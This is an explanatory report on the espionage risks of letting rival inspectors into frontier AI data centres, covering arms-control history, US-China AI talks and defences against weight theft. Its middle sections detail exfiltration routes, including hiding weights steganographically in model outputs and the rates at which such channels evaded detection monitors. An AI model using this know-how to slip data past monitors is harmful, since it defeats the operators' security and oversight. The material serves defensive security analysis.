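# Counterintelligence risks of admitting rival inspectors into AI facilities

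## Why would a government fear the inspectors it has agreed to admit?

Counterintelligence is the work of keeping a country's secrets from other states' spies. Many arms control agreements between rivals make that work harder because they rely on inspections, in which officials from the rival state or an international body enter a country's bases and factories to check that it is keeping its promises. Inspectors who can see enough to confirm a promise can usually see other things as well. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and each government quietly accepted the other's, as Vaynman noted in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of how new technology affects arms control.

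The same difficulty would arise if rivals such as the United States and China agreed to limit or monitor frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. No state is known to have inspected a rival's frontier AI facility. Any assessment of the risk therefore relies partly on decades of weapons inspections and partly on proposals that no rivals have tried.

### What the inspectors would come for

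Suppose two governments agree that neither will train an AI model beyond a certain size without first running safety tests on it. Each will want proof that the other is complying, but little of that proof is visible from outside. A satellite can photograph a data centre, the warehouse of computers on which companies train and run AI, and an analyst can roughly estimate its power use from the cooling equipment. But an analyst can't tell from this what the computers are doing. Finding out requires sending people or putting instruments inside the building, which also contains most of what its owner would least like a rival to have. The host is the state or company that owns the facility, and the inspecting party is the state or international body that sends the inspectors.

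Inspectors might have several jobs in an AI facility. The simplest is to count the chips, the specialised processors that do the computing, and compare the total with the number the host declared. They might also check declared training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. A frontier model's run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and inspectors would want to know that it went as the host described and that no undeclared run took place alongside it. Or they might check that the machines run only code the agreement authorises, or that the host carried out the safety tests it reported and used the same model it later released. Some of these jobs bring inspectors much closer to the host's secrets than others. Counting chips means walking along racks of hardware, while checking a safety test means dealing with the model itself.

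The inspectors could be the rival's own officials, as in the American and Soviet missile inspections, or staff of an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Formally, an international inspector does not answer to the rival government, but they are still a citizen of some country, and the host may wonder who else will hear about the visit.

The most obvious thing to steal is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A rival who copied them could run the model on suitable computers without paying for the chips, electricity and months of work that went into training it. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and settings that make training or running a model cheaper or better. They could improve every model a rival trained afterwards, and a state short of advanced chips has the most to gain from methods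 that use fewer of them. Security practices include who may enter which room, how the networks connect, what sets off an alarm, and which weaknesses the staff know about but have not fixed. A rival could use this information to plan a later theft or sabotage.

Inspectors can learn some of this without stealing anything. Whatever an inspection reveals beyond whether the host is complying is called collateral information, and even inspectors who do not want it will learn some.

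### The transparency-security trade-off

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that more inspection often does not help rivals agree to limit their arms, because information that proves compliance can also help a rival harm the host. They called this the transparency-security trade-off. It adds to the usual explanation for why such agreements are rare, which is the fear of cheating. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to notice the other's violations while keeping enough secret to preserve the balance of power between them, and these requirements conflict.

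The inspecting party needs enough openness to detect a violation in time to respond, but the host can allow only so much before the disclosures themselves weaken it. There is room for a deal if the host can safely allow more openness than the inspecting party needs. If the inspecting party needs more than the host can safely allow, there is no room for a deal, even when both governments would have kept the agreement and been better off with it.

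How much openness inspection needs, and how much the host can tolerate, depend on what the agreement limits. Vaynman points out that verifying limits on large things like warships takes little openness, whereas detecting a violation that would greatly change the balance of power, such as a secretly built nuclear weapon, takes a lot. The host can tolerate less when the thing under inspection sits next to other secrets, or when its security establishment was already closed. Frontier AI seems to need a lot of openness while the host can tolerate little. The machines look much the same whatever they compute, so a forbidden training run is hard to spot, and if the technology matters as much as governments now claim, one hidden run could matter a great deal. The same halls also hold weights and code that the inspectors have no business seeing. This is an argument from analogy, since nobody has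 measured either amount for AI, and people disagree about whether the risk is a reason to keep inspectors out altogether.

Some loss of secrecy is unavoidable. If states agree not to deploy a weapon at their military bases, each has to reveal where its bases are before its rival can check, and the rival could use those locations to choose targets. Similarly, under a limit on computing power, an honest count of the chips at each site would reveal how much computing power the host has and where it is. The host can do something about the rest of the loss, which comes from what inspectors learn incidentally.

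### What makes the trade-off milder or harsher

In her article, Vaynman examines how the means of monitoring make the trade-off more or less severe. She considers what a state can see unaided, the host's control over what the monitoring collects, and concealment.

States already watch each other with satellites and other intelligence sources that don't need the observed state's consent. Arms control treaties call these national technical means. An agreement that states can verify this way avoids the trade-off, because the satellites would pass overhead with or without it. Rivals can agree on more as satellites become able to pick out smaller objects and to take images more often and at lower cost. Satellites also reduce what a visit gives away. Once commercial images of a base are on sale, a visit no longer reveals its location, and the same is presumably true of a very large data centre.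 But watching from outside can depend on the other side not knowing how it is done. In 1979 the United States worried that the Soviet Union had acquired secret details of American reconnaissance satellites and could now hide things from them. Congressional leaders questioned whether they could still rely on national technical means to verify SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

When monitoring from outside a facility is not enough, much depends on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the host's ability to confirm for itself what a monitoring method can and cannot collect. She illustrates this by treating a human inspector as a piece of equipment. The host can decide where the inspector goes, when the visit starts and how long it lasts, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around. Even if it confiscates every notebook, it cannot verify what the inspector remembers.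 A mounted camera offers more demonstrable control because the host and the inspecting party can fix its line of sight and resolution.

A host may find it harder to trust the limits on a sophisticated sensor than the limits on a human inspector, because everyone knows roughly what human eyes can do. To convince the host that the sensor collects only what the two sides agreed, the inspecting party may have to explain how it works, and that explanation may itself be a valuable secret. Old and familiar equipment has an advantage here. Vaynman, writing about AI that helps to verify limits on other weapons, rates it poorly as a monitoring tool because a host would know too little about the algorithms to judge what they could extract from the data it handed over.

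If a state gets better at hiding violations, its rival will need to see more to feel equally sure of its compliance. If a state gets better at hiding secrets that the agreement does not cover, it can safely let inspectors see more. Vaynman suspects that most new concealment techniques have both effects. Encryption, for example, can keep an inspector from learning a model's weights, but it can also keep the inspector from finding out that the weights belong to a forbidden model. Vaynman does not claim that adding up the factors gives an answer, and says that for some technologies there is too little data to tell which effect will be larger.

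### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests show the trade-off in numbers. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban covering every kind of test. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air fairly reliably, but the record of a small underground explosion can resemble that of an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send a team to the site of a suspicious tremor. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and the Americans had come down from about twenty to seven. Khrushchev regarded such visits as an opening for spies and would not offer more.

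That August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The ban covered roughly the tests that could be detected without on-site inspections. The two superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

The figures three and seven are limited evidence, because they were bargaining positions and President Kennedy also had to think about what a doubtful Senate would accept. The two sides also had not settled how large an area a team could search or who would be on it, and a counterintelligence officer might care more about those terms than about the number of visits. Still, the case fits the pattern that Coe and Vaynman describe, since the sides reached agreement except where someone had to enter the other's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force,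 has a worldwide network of sensors that detect shocks in the ground, the sea and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. It also provides for on-site inspections, and Vaynman considers it a strength of the treaty that member states understand the collection methods well and have even practised verification together.

### The American and Chinese talks by December 2026

In the summer of 1963 Washington and Moscow also set up their hotline, which required no inspections. The United States and China are at about that stage with AI. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), they agreed to hold government talks on AI after a 2023 summit in San Francisco, and held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed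 in Beijing to resume talks.

At their summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each could contact the other about AI incidents. (American documents call these "SI incidents" because the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence".) War on the Rocks (2026) noted that neither agreement includes any means of verification or enforcement, and classed both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps by which rivals try to avoid misunderstanding each other.

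It is unclear whether the channel has started working, or when. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in the October CCTV programme that he understood it was already running. But Reuters reported in mid-November, in a story that VOA (2026) summarised, that the channel was not yet operational and that officials had mostly been contacting each other directly. The Reuters account probably deserves more weight because it is later and relies on people briefed on the preparations.

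The two leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said beforehand that the two sides would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and would compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither measure requires one country to let the other into its laboratories. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination so that AI always stays under human control.

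Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but, when asked what these would be, said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The promise would be hard to verify in any case, because the evidence lies in each country's military command systems, which both governments would be very reluctant to show each other.

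Nothing the two governments have announced from the Washington and Shenzhen summits includes inspection, whether by each other's officials or by an international body. Officials had scheduled a further round of the dialogue for 27 November to work out cooperation in more detail, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Preparation has gone further outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese researchers, sets out ways the two countries might check each other's claims.

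The political prospects for anything more intrusive look poor. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that Trump, speaking at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, rejected "globalist" regulation of AI and any other restraint on it. Days before he met Xi, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration committing them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In early December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year,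 according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), but their armed forces were still making slow progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents between them.

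## Could inspectors get model weights out of a data centre?

Model weights are probably the most valuable thing a thief could take from an AI facility, but their size makes them hard to take. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a spy can't memorise them or pass them on by word of mouth, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. An inspector could remember a conversation or the layout of a room, but would need an object to carry the weights out or a connection to send them through.

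### The routes, and what a visitor adds

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking model weights. They include planted devices, bribery, extortion and "organizationally approved access", according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. An inspector's access is close to the last of these, since the host has knowingly let in someone whose government may want the weights.

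The simplest theft is to copy the weights onto a storage device and leave with it. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so a quick search of bags at the door may miss it. The thief also needs a machine that can output the weights in readable form and enough time to copy them, which is about 17 minutes per terabyte for a drive that writes a gigabyte a second. An inspector who counts chips under escort has neither the machine nor the time. The danger is greater if the job involves the model itself, such as repeating a safety test, because somebody then has to log in to a computer that holds the weights. A remote hacker can't carry a drive out, so an inspector's presence makes this kind of theft easier unless the host bans visitors' electronics and has its own staff operate the computer.

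An inspector's presence would help much less with a theft over the facility's network, since hackers can attempt that remotely. The host has to watch both the main network, which carries customers' traffic, and the management network, which technicians use to maintain the machines. Inspection could still create a new opening if the agreement calls for instruments that report continuously to the outside. A network tap, which copies the traffic passing through a cable, would have access to a great deal of data, and its reporting line would be a new outgoing connection from the building. The host would want to examine any such device before installing it.

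Physical presence matters most for planting a device. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) argues that in colocation, where rival companies rent space in the same data centre, a tenant or technician with regular access could hide surveillance equipment near another company's machines, or replace an ordinary component with one altered to send information elsewhere. It gives no example of anyone stealing model weights this way. The contractors Shah and Feldman worry about also come and go constantly, whereas inspectors visit only occasionally, and the host can accompany them and search the rooms afterwards. But hiding a device may take only a moment, and it could go on working long after the inspectors have left. To steal weights, it would still have to send out a terabyte of data without anyone noticing.

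Chips also give off radio waves and draw power in patterns that depend on what they are computing. Attackers can measure these emissions and power patterns to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and notes that independent researchers struggle to study it because the designs are not public. Measuring is generally easier from close by, so a visit helps, especially if the inspectors bring instruments. But this method is better suited to stealing a key, which may be only 32 bytes long, than to stealing the weights. The thief would still need an encrypted copy of the weights from somewhere else.

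Finally, an inspector could recruit an employee who already has access to the weights. Intelligence services can approach employees without an inspection, but a visit helps them find out who works on what and gives them a respectable reason to stay in touch. The host can limit this by deciding which staff meet the inspectors.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model's weights are individual numbers called parameters. One trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An unrestricted connection of one gigabit a second would carry them out in about 2 hours 13 minutes.

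A thief who wants to avoid notice has to take the data out more slowly. One method is steganography, which means hiding data inside innocent-looking messages, such as the text that the model sends to its customers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at many points two different tokens would do almost equally well. A thief who controls the server can use the choice between them to encode a 0 or a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer can read the message.

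Suppose the thief can hide 0.03 bits in each token, or about one bit in every 33 tokens, and the service produces a million tokens a second. The hidden channel carries 30,000 bits a second and needs about eight and a half years to move the weights, by which time the model would be of little use to anyone. But a 100-kilobyte file, which can hold passwords or a good deal of unpublished code, takes only about 27 seconds. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) warned that a valuable algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines long.

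These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The million tokens a second is a round number for a large service, and 0.03 bits is roughly the rate at which simulated thieves escaped detection on one model in an experiment published in October 2026. The calculation also assumes that the accomplices receive every token from the service, which greatly favours the thief. The table changes one assumption at a time.

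| Assumption changed | Time for the weights | Time for a 100-kilobyte file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 years | 27 seconds |
| Thief compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter | 15 months | 27 seconds |
| Thief compresses the weights to 0.1 bits per parameter | 39 days | 27 seconds |
| Accomplices receive only one token in 500 | 4,200 years | 3 hours 42 minutes |

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models so that they run efficiently, but a thief only needs to rebuild the model later, so they can compress it further and repair the damage with some extra training. When the researchers compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The retraining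 used about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model to about 1.5 bits, with much less retraining, cut its score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent. The 0.1-bit figure comes from a 70-billion-parameter model. Brown and colleagues measured how closely its compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test whether the model still worked. So 15 months is plausible but unproven for a frontier model, and 39 days is more a warning of what might be possible than an estimate.

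The figure of one token in 500 follows from the researchers' assumption that a provider would notice if more than 0.2 per cent of its users were fake accounts. They also calculated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each. They assumed that nobody checked the outputs and that the thief could use a tenth of everything 200,000 fake accounts received. If those accounts received only text, the theft would take about 6,000 days for the full weights, or 188 days if the weights were compressed 32-fold. If each account also received one image a day, the times would fall to about 118 days and less than four, because images contain far more data than text. The calculation also assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, however active the thief is, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

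### Limits on outgoing data

The host can restrict how much data leaves the building. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, whatever method they used. But the limit must leave room for the model's answers to reach customers. By their count a token takes at most about 17 bits to send, so a service producing a million tokens a second needs an allowance of about 17 million bits a second. A thief who used all of that allowance to send weights would have the whole terabyte in five and a half days. The limit lengthens the theft from two hours to several days, which gives the host's security staff some time to notice.

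A host can set a tighter limit if it compresses the answers first, because text usually compresses much better than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues got model answers down to about 3 per cent of their original size by asking the model for a short rewrite and compressing the result. In a more extreme method they tried, a small model drafts an answer, puts ten yes-or-no questions to a large model and revises the draft, so only ten bits pass from the large model to the small one. On the easier tests, this fixed between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one could solve, compared with between 7 and 38 per cent on the harder tests.

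Not all of this improvement came from the large model, because the small model did nearly as well on several tests, and slightly better on some, when it answered its own questions. The researchers suggest keeping the most capable models behind a weaker one that talks to customers, so that only yes-or-no answers need to leave the strongest model. They tested the method on maths, science and programming problems with checkable answers, and nobody knows how well it would work for advice or essays.

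Limits on outgoing data should be easier to apply to inspectors than to customers, because inspectors need much less data. A list of chip counts or yes-or-no results takes up a few kilobytes. If the host allowed each visiting team to take away 10 megabytes, removing a terabyte of weights would take 100,000 visits. But 10 megabytes is ample for source code, so the limit would protect weights much better than smaller secrets. Nor would it stop an inspector from smuggling out data on a memory card that the host failed to find.

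### Checking outputs for hidden data

Within whatever limit the host sets, it can check whether the outgoing text is what the model would have written. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, using a number called a seed to generate the random choices. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same text. In practice, the chips introduce tiny rounding differences, which occasionally change the result when two tokens were almost tied. The host has to distinguish these accidents from deliberate changes.

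Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a system to detect weights hidden in a model's answers. The service logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random selection with a clean copy of the model, scores how likely each token was given the seed, and passes large discrepancies to the security team. This takes less computing than producing the answers did, because the server has the full text and can check every token in a single pass. If one message in a hundred carries hidden data, re-running 460 random messages gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

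They tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated how much data anyone could hide in tokens that the check would accept, so the result doesn't depend on guessing how a thief would behave. For the largest model this was less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the text, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. In their example, with a thousand gigabytes of daily traffic, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the false alarm rate as under 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions, a difference that could mean up to 100 times as many false alarms to follow up.

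The method only detects hidden messages, so the host still has to act on the alarms. It also assumes that the logs are complete, the checking server is secure, and the thief can neither tamper with the seeds nor predict which messages the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody steals hardware or measures emissions, which are among the things a visitor is best placed to attempt. Because the checking server holds a full copy of the weights, they suggest that it should send out only its verdict. That advice would matter even more if inspectors asked to do the re-running themselves.

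A patient thief might change so little in each answer that no single token looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor intended to catch this by adding up evidence over many answers. It uses only differences at points where the two leading tokens were not close, which rounding errors rarely cause. Counting every difference does not work, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the differences it uses are more common than in honest traffic, and sets off an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the monitor runs, provided that the traffic stays like the honest traffic used to calibrate it.

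They tested it on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. When the thief did not know the seed, the monitor caught every theft, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. They also tried the earlier token-by-token test, with an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. It missed all of these thefts and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results for separate tokens.

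A thief who knows the seed can see where the near-ties are and hide data only there. The monitor still caught this thief in every stream on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, at 0.026 bits per token. On a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught the thief in none at 0.03 bits, because honest traffic from that model contained more differences to hide among. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a channel this slow might delay the theft of weights but would not stop small secrets from leaking.

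The test doesn't show whether such a thief would go undetected for long. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 answers contain about 70,000 tokens, enough to hide roughly 2,100 bits, or a couple of sentences of text. Hiding the 100-kilobyte file would take about 27 million tokens. The monitor might catch the thief before then, especially if the host calibrated it on more than the 125 answers used here. But a thief who stayed within the normal range of differences could escape detection indefinitely. The accomplice in the experiment also had the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which some commercial services do not provide.

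To help trace a theft, a host could hide a different mark in the copy of the weights at each inspected site. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that records a date and a location. It survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. If the rival's model turned up with one of these marks, the host would know which building the weights came from, but not whether an inspector, a hacker or an employee had taken them.

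### How well do companies protect weights now?

How much an inspection adds to the risk depends on how secure the facility was beforehand. In 2024 the RAND authors proposed five security levels, known as SL1 to SL5, which describe the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
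- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which those powers give top priority.

A rival government that badly wanted a model's weights, and had inspectors in the building to help, would be an SL5 problem.

Companies seem to be well short of that, but the evidence is thin. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. This was her own judgement, and she said that nobody had stated it publicly. The task force's page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, similarly describes even the best current practice as falling short of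 SL5. Researchers at RAND who later studied the protection of algorithmic secrets suggested only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

There seems to be no independent public rating of any company's security, and one would be hard to produce. AI Lab Watch, a commentary site on AI companies, argues that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, because outsiders can't see enough. Security levels also change as companies and attackers improve, so Thiergart's estimate may now be too high or too low.

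*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first attempt to turn the top security level, SL5, into a standard that AI data centres could follow. The standard might leave little room for some kinds of inspection. Thiergart had said in her talk that SL5 could involve moving towards cutting systems off from outside networks, and that added complexity gives attackers more to exploit. A host that had cut its systems off would have to make an exception for any inspection instrument that sends data outside, or insist on instruments whose readings a person carries out of the building.

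## What could inspectors learn without taking any files?

Inspectors who leave with no electronics or papers can still remember what they saw and heard. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, but an algorithmic secret can be short enough to remember. Many are far smaller than the 100-kilobyte file that a thief could smuggle out in 27 seconds in the earlier calculation, and a search at the gate can't detect a memorised secret.

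*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, adapts the five security levels for weights to the protection of methods. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who needs them for work. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The workshop's experts worried most about spying through people.

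Planted devices are also more dangerous when secrets take up little data. An hour of speech, compressed to 8,000 bits a second, takes up only 3.6 megabytes. The RAND report describes a 2004 case in which Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and hid listening devices in the cabinet room during talks on an oil treaty.

### What an overheard idea could be worth

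Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government protection and had reason to choose a striking figure, but the figure is plausible. If a training run costs a billion dollars, a method that cuts the computing by a tenth saves $100 million.

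Some published methods are just as short. In 2022 Google DeepMind reported that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same amount of computing. An inspector could remember the lesson to train a smaller model on more text. Developers also save money by storing numbers less precisely during training. Using 16 bits per number instead of 32 halves the data chips have to move, although developers must rescale some numbers to keep training stable.

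Improvements like these add up quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the fall in cost at about fourfold a year. But much of this progress came from methods that the whole field shares, so these figures overstate what any one company's secrets are worth.

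Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared progress from differences between companies. They compared the computing used to train 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress made training about 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. Microsoft, the most efficient company, used its computing about 60 times as effectively as small developers did, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used its computing 2.3 times as effectively. These differences partly reflect good data and skilled engineering, which an inspector can't pick up from a conversation. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, so the company figures are a poor guide to the value of any one method.

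In the same study, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the most capable models. The computing power used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any gain from better methods. A state with few advanced chips therefore probably could not reach the frontier on stolen ideas alone, though those ideas would help it build good smaller models.

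A rival must also be able to use what it learns. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip, to develop. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that some innovations, including the transformer, save more as training runs get bigger, so they favour developers with the most chips. An inspector might therefore do most harm by learning which ideas survived a large test and which the host abandoned, because the rival could then skip the most expensive experiments.

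### How long the secrets last

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. Nobody seems to have measured how long rivals typically take to rediscover a secret method, so the best evidence is how quickly they match each other's models. In Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited Epoch AI's research and put the best open models, whose developers publish the weights, three to six months behind the best closed ones. Scher likewise thinks the open community may be several months behind.

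However, a rival can match a model without rediscovering the methods behind it. One way is distillation, training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Google has complained about this, and Fast Company Middle East reported an allegation that someone had prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked. A method could therefore stay secret and useful after rivals had caught up in other ways.

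Comparing released models also misses the months that leading models spend in use inside a company before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on what AI company employees know. If open rivals then needed another three to six months to catch up, the methods could have been worth stealing for 10 to 13 months. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and companies now release models much more often.

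An agreement that stopped research could make a leak more valuable. Scher guesses that criminalising some frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of what it was, and calls the figure speculative. With so few people doing the research, rivals would take longer to rediscover a method, and a government that planned to cheat could use a stolen one for years.

### What a visitor could notice on site

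Inspectors would learn a good deal about the building even if nobody discussed research with them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that data centre inspectors could record chip identifiers, read logs of what the chips had done, look for signs of tampering and check that the host had the required security measures in place. For that last check, the host would have to show a rival the site's defences. The table gives rough judgements of how a rival could use what its inspectors noticed.

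| What a visitor could notice | Building models | Hacking or recruiting | Targeting the site in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster layout and wiring | Useful: shows how many chips work together and how they exchange data | Useful: shows which equipment carries the traffic | Some use: shows which halls matter most |
| Cooling and power design | Some use: a rival could copy a design that packs chips more tightly | Some use: identifies control systems to attack | Very useful: shows which parts have no backup |
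| Chip types and failure rates | Useful: shows how much computing the host really gets | Some use: identifies equipment with known flaws | Little use |
| Staff names and roles | Little use | Very useful: shows whom to approach or impersonate | Little use |
| Work schedules | Little use | Useful: shows when few people are watching | Some use: helps saboteurs choose a time |
| Doors, cameras and guards | No use | Useful: helps someone return to plant a device | Useful: helps saboteurs get in |

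A host may have reason to keep its chip failure rate secret, because chips break often enough to affect a large training run. If a chip lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 loses about 55 a day, and one failure can interrupt work on thousands of other chips. A rival that knew the failure rate and how quickly the host's staff restarted interrupted runs could estimate the host's useful computing much better than from a chip count alone. It might also learn how to waste less of its own computing.

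Small details about equipment can help hackers too. Shah and Feldman point out that flaws regularly turn up in AI chips and in data centres' management and cooling systems. If an inspector read the make and version off a control panel, a hacker could use them to choose which flaw to try in an attack from another country.

Knowledge of a building's weaknesses can also stay useful for longer than knowledge of a training method. A company can change its passwords the day after a visit, but it can't easily move a wall or a power line. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, visited an American company's data centre with former special forces specialists for a report on data centre security. He warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that it might be impossible to upgrade dozens of sites to the security they need. Officials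 and operators also told Harris and his co-author about an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. That account is second-hand, and it doesn't show that knowledge of the building helped the attackers.

### What a rival can already see from outside

Much of the information useful for targeting is available without an inspection. Frontier data centres draw hundreds of megawatts and stand at known addresses, so a rival can "locate, measure, and degrade" them, in the words of Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Besides satellite images and estimates of power use, Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records of chip shipments and financial records, which may show who paid for the chips. A host could build underground or disguise a site's power use, but that would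 not hide a site it had declared for inspection.

A visit would give little help to a rival that wants to hit a data centre with a missile. It would be more useful to one that wants to disable the site quietly, because outsiders can't easily see which pump serves which hall or how long the backup power lasts. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which gives them some protection from attack. Information from inside the building could weaken that protection by making sabotage easier.

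The host's methods are much safer from outsiders, who can't see what the chips are computing. Outsiders can partly reconstruct staff lists, because researchers often put their names on papers and list their employers on professional networking sites. A visit could still reveal who makes the decisions, who has access to the weights and who seems unhappy at work.

### Interviews with researchers

Interviews are probably the part of an inspection most likely to expose algorithmic secrets. An agreement that limited only the number of chips might need few interviews, but one that limited research would be hard to check any other way, because experiments can run on too few chips to detect. Scher lists 28 ways governments might verify such an agreement, including interviews with researchers and officials about whether banned research has continued. His model is a draft treaty to halt the development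 of AI far more capable than people. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Wasil and colleagues also propose interviews at AI companies, partly to hear employees' concerns about safety.

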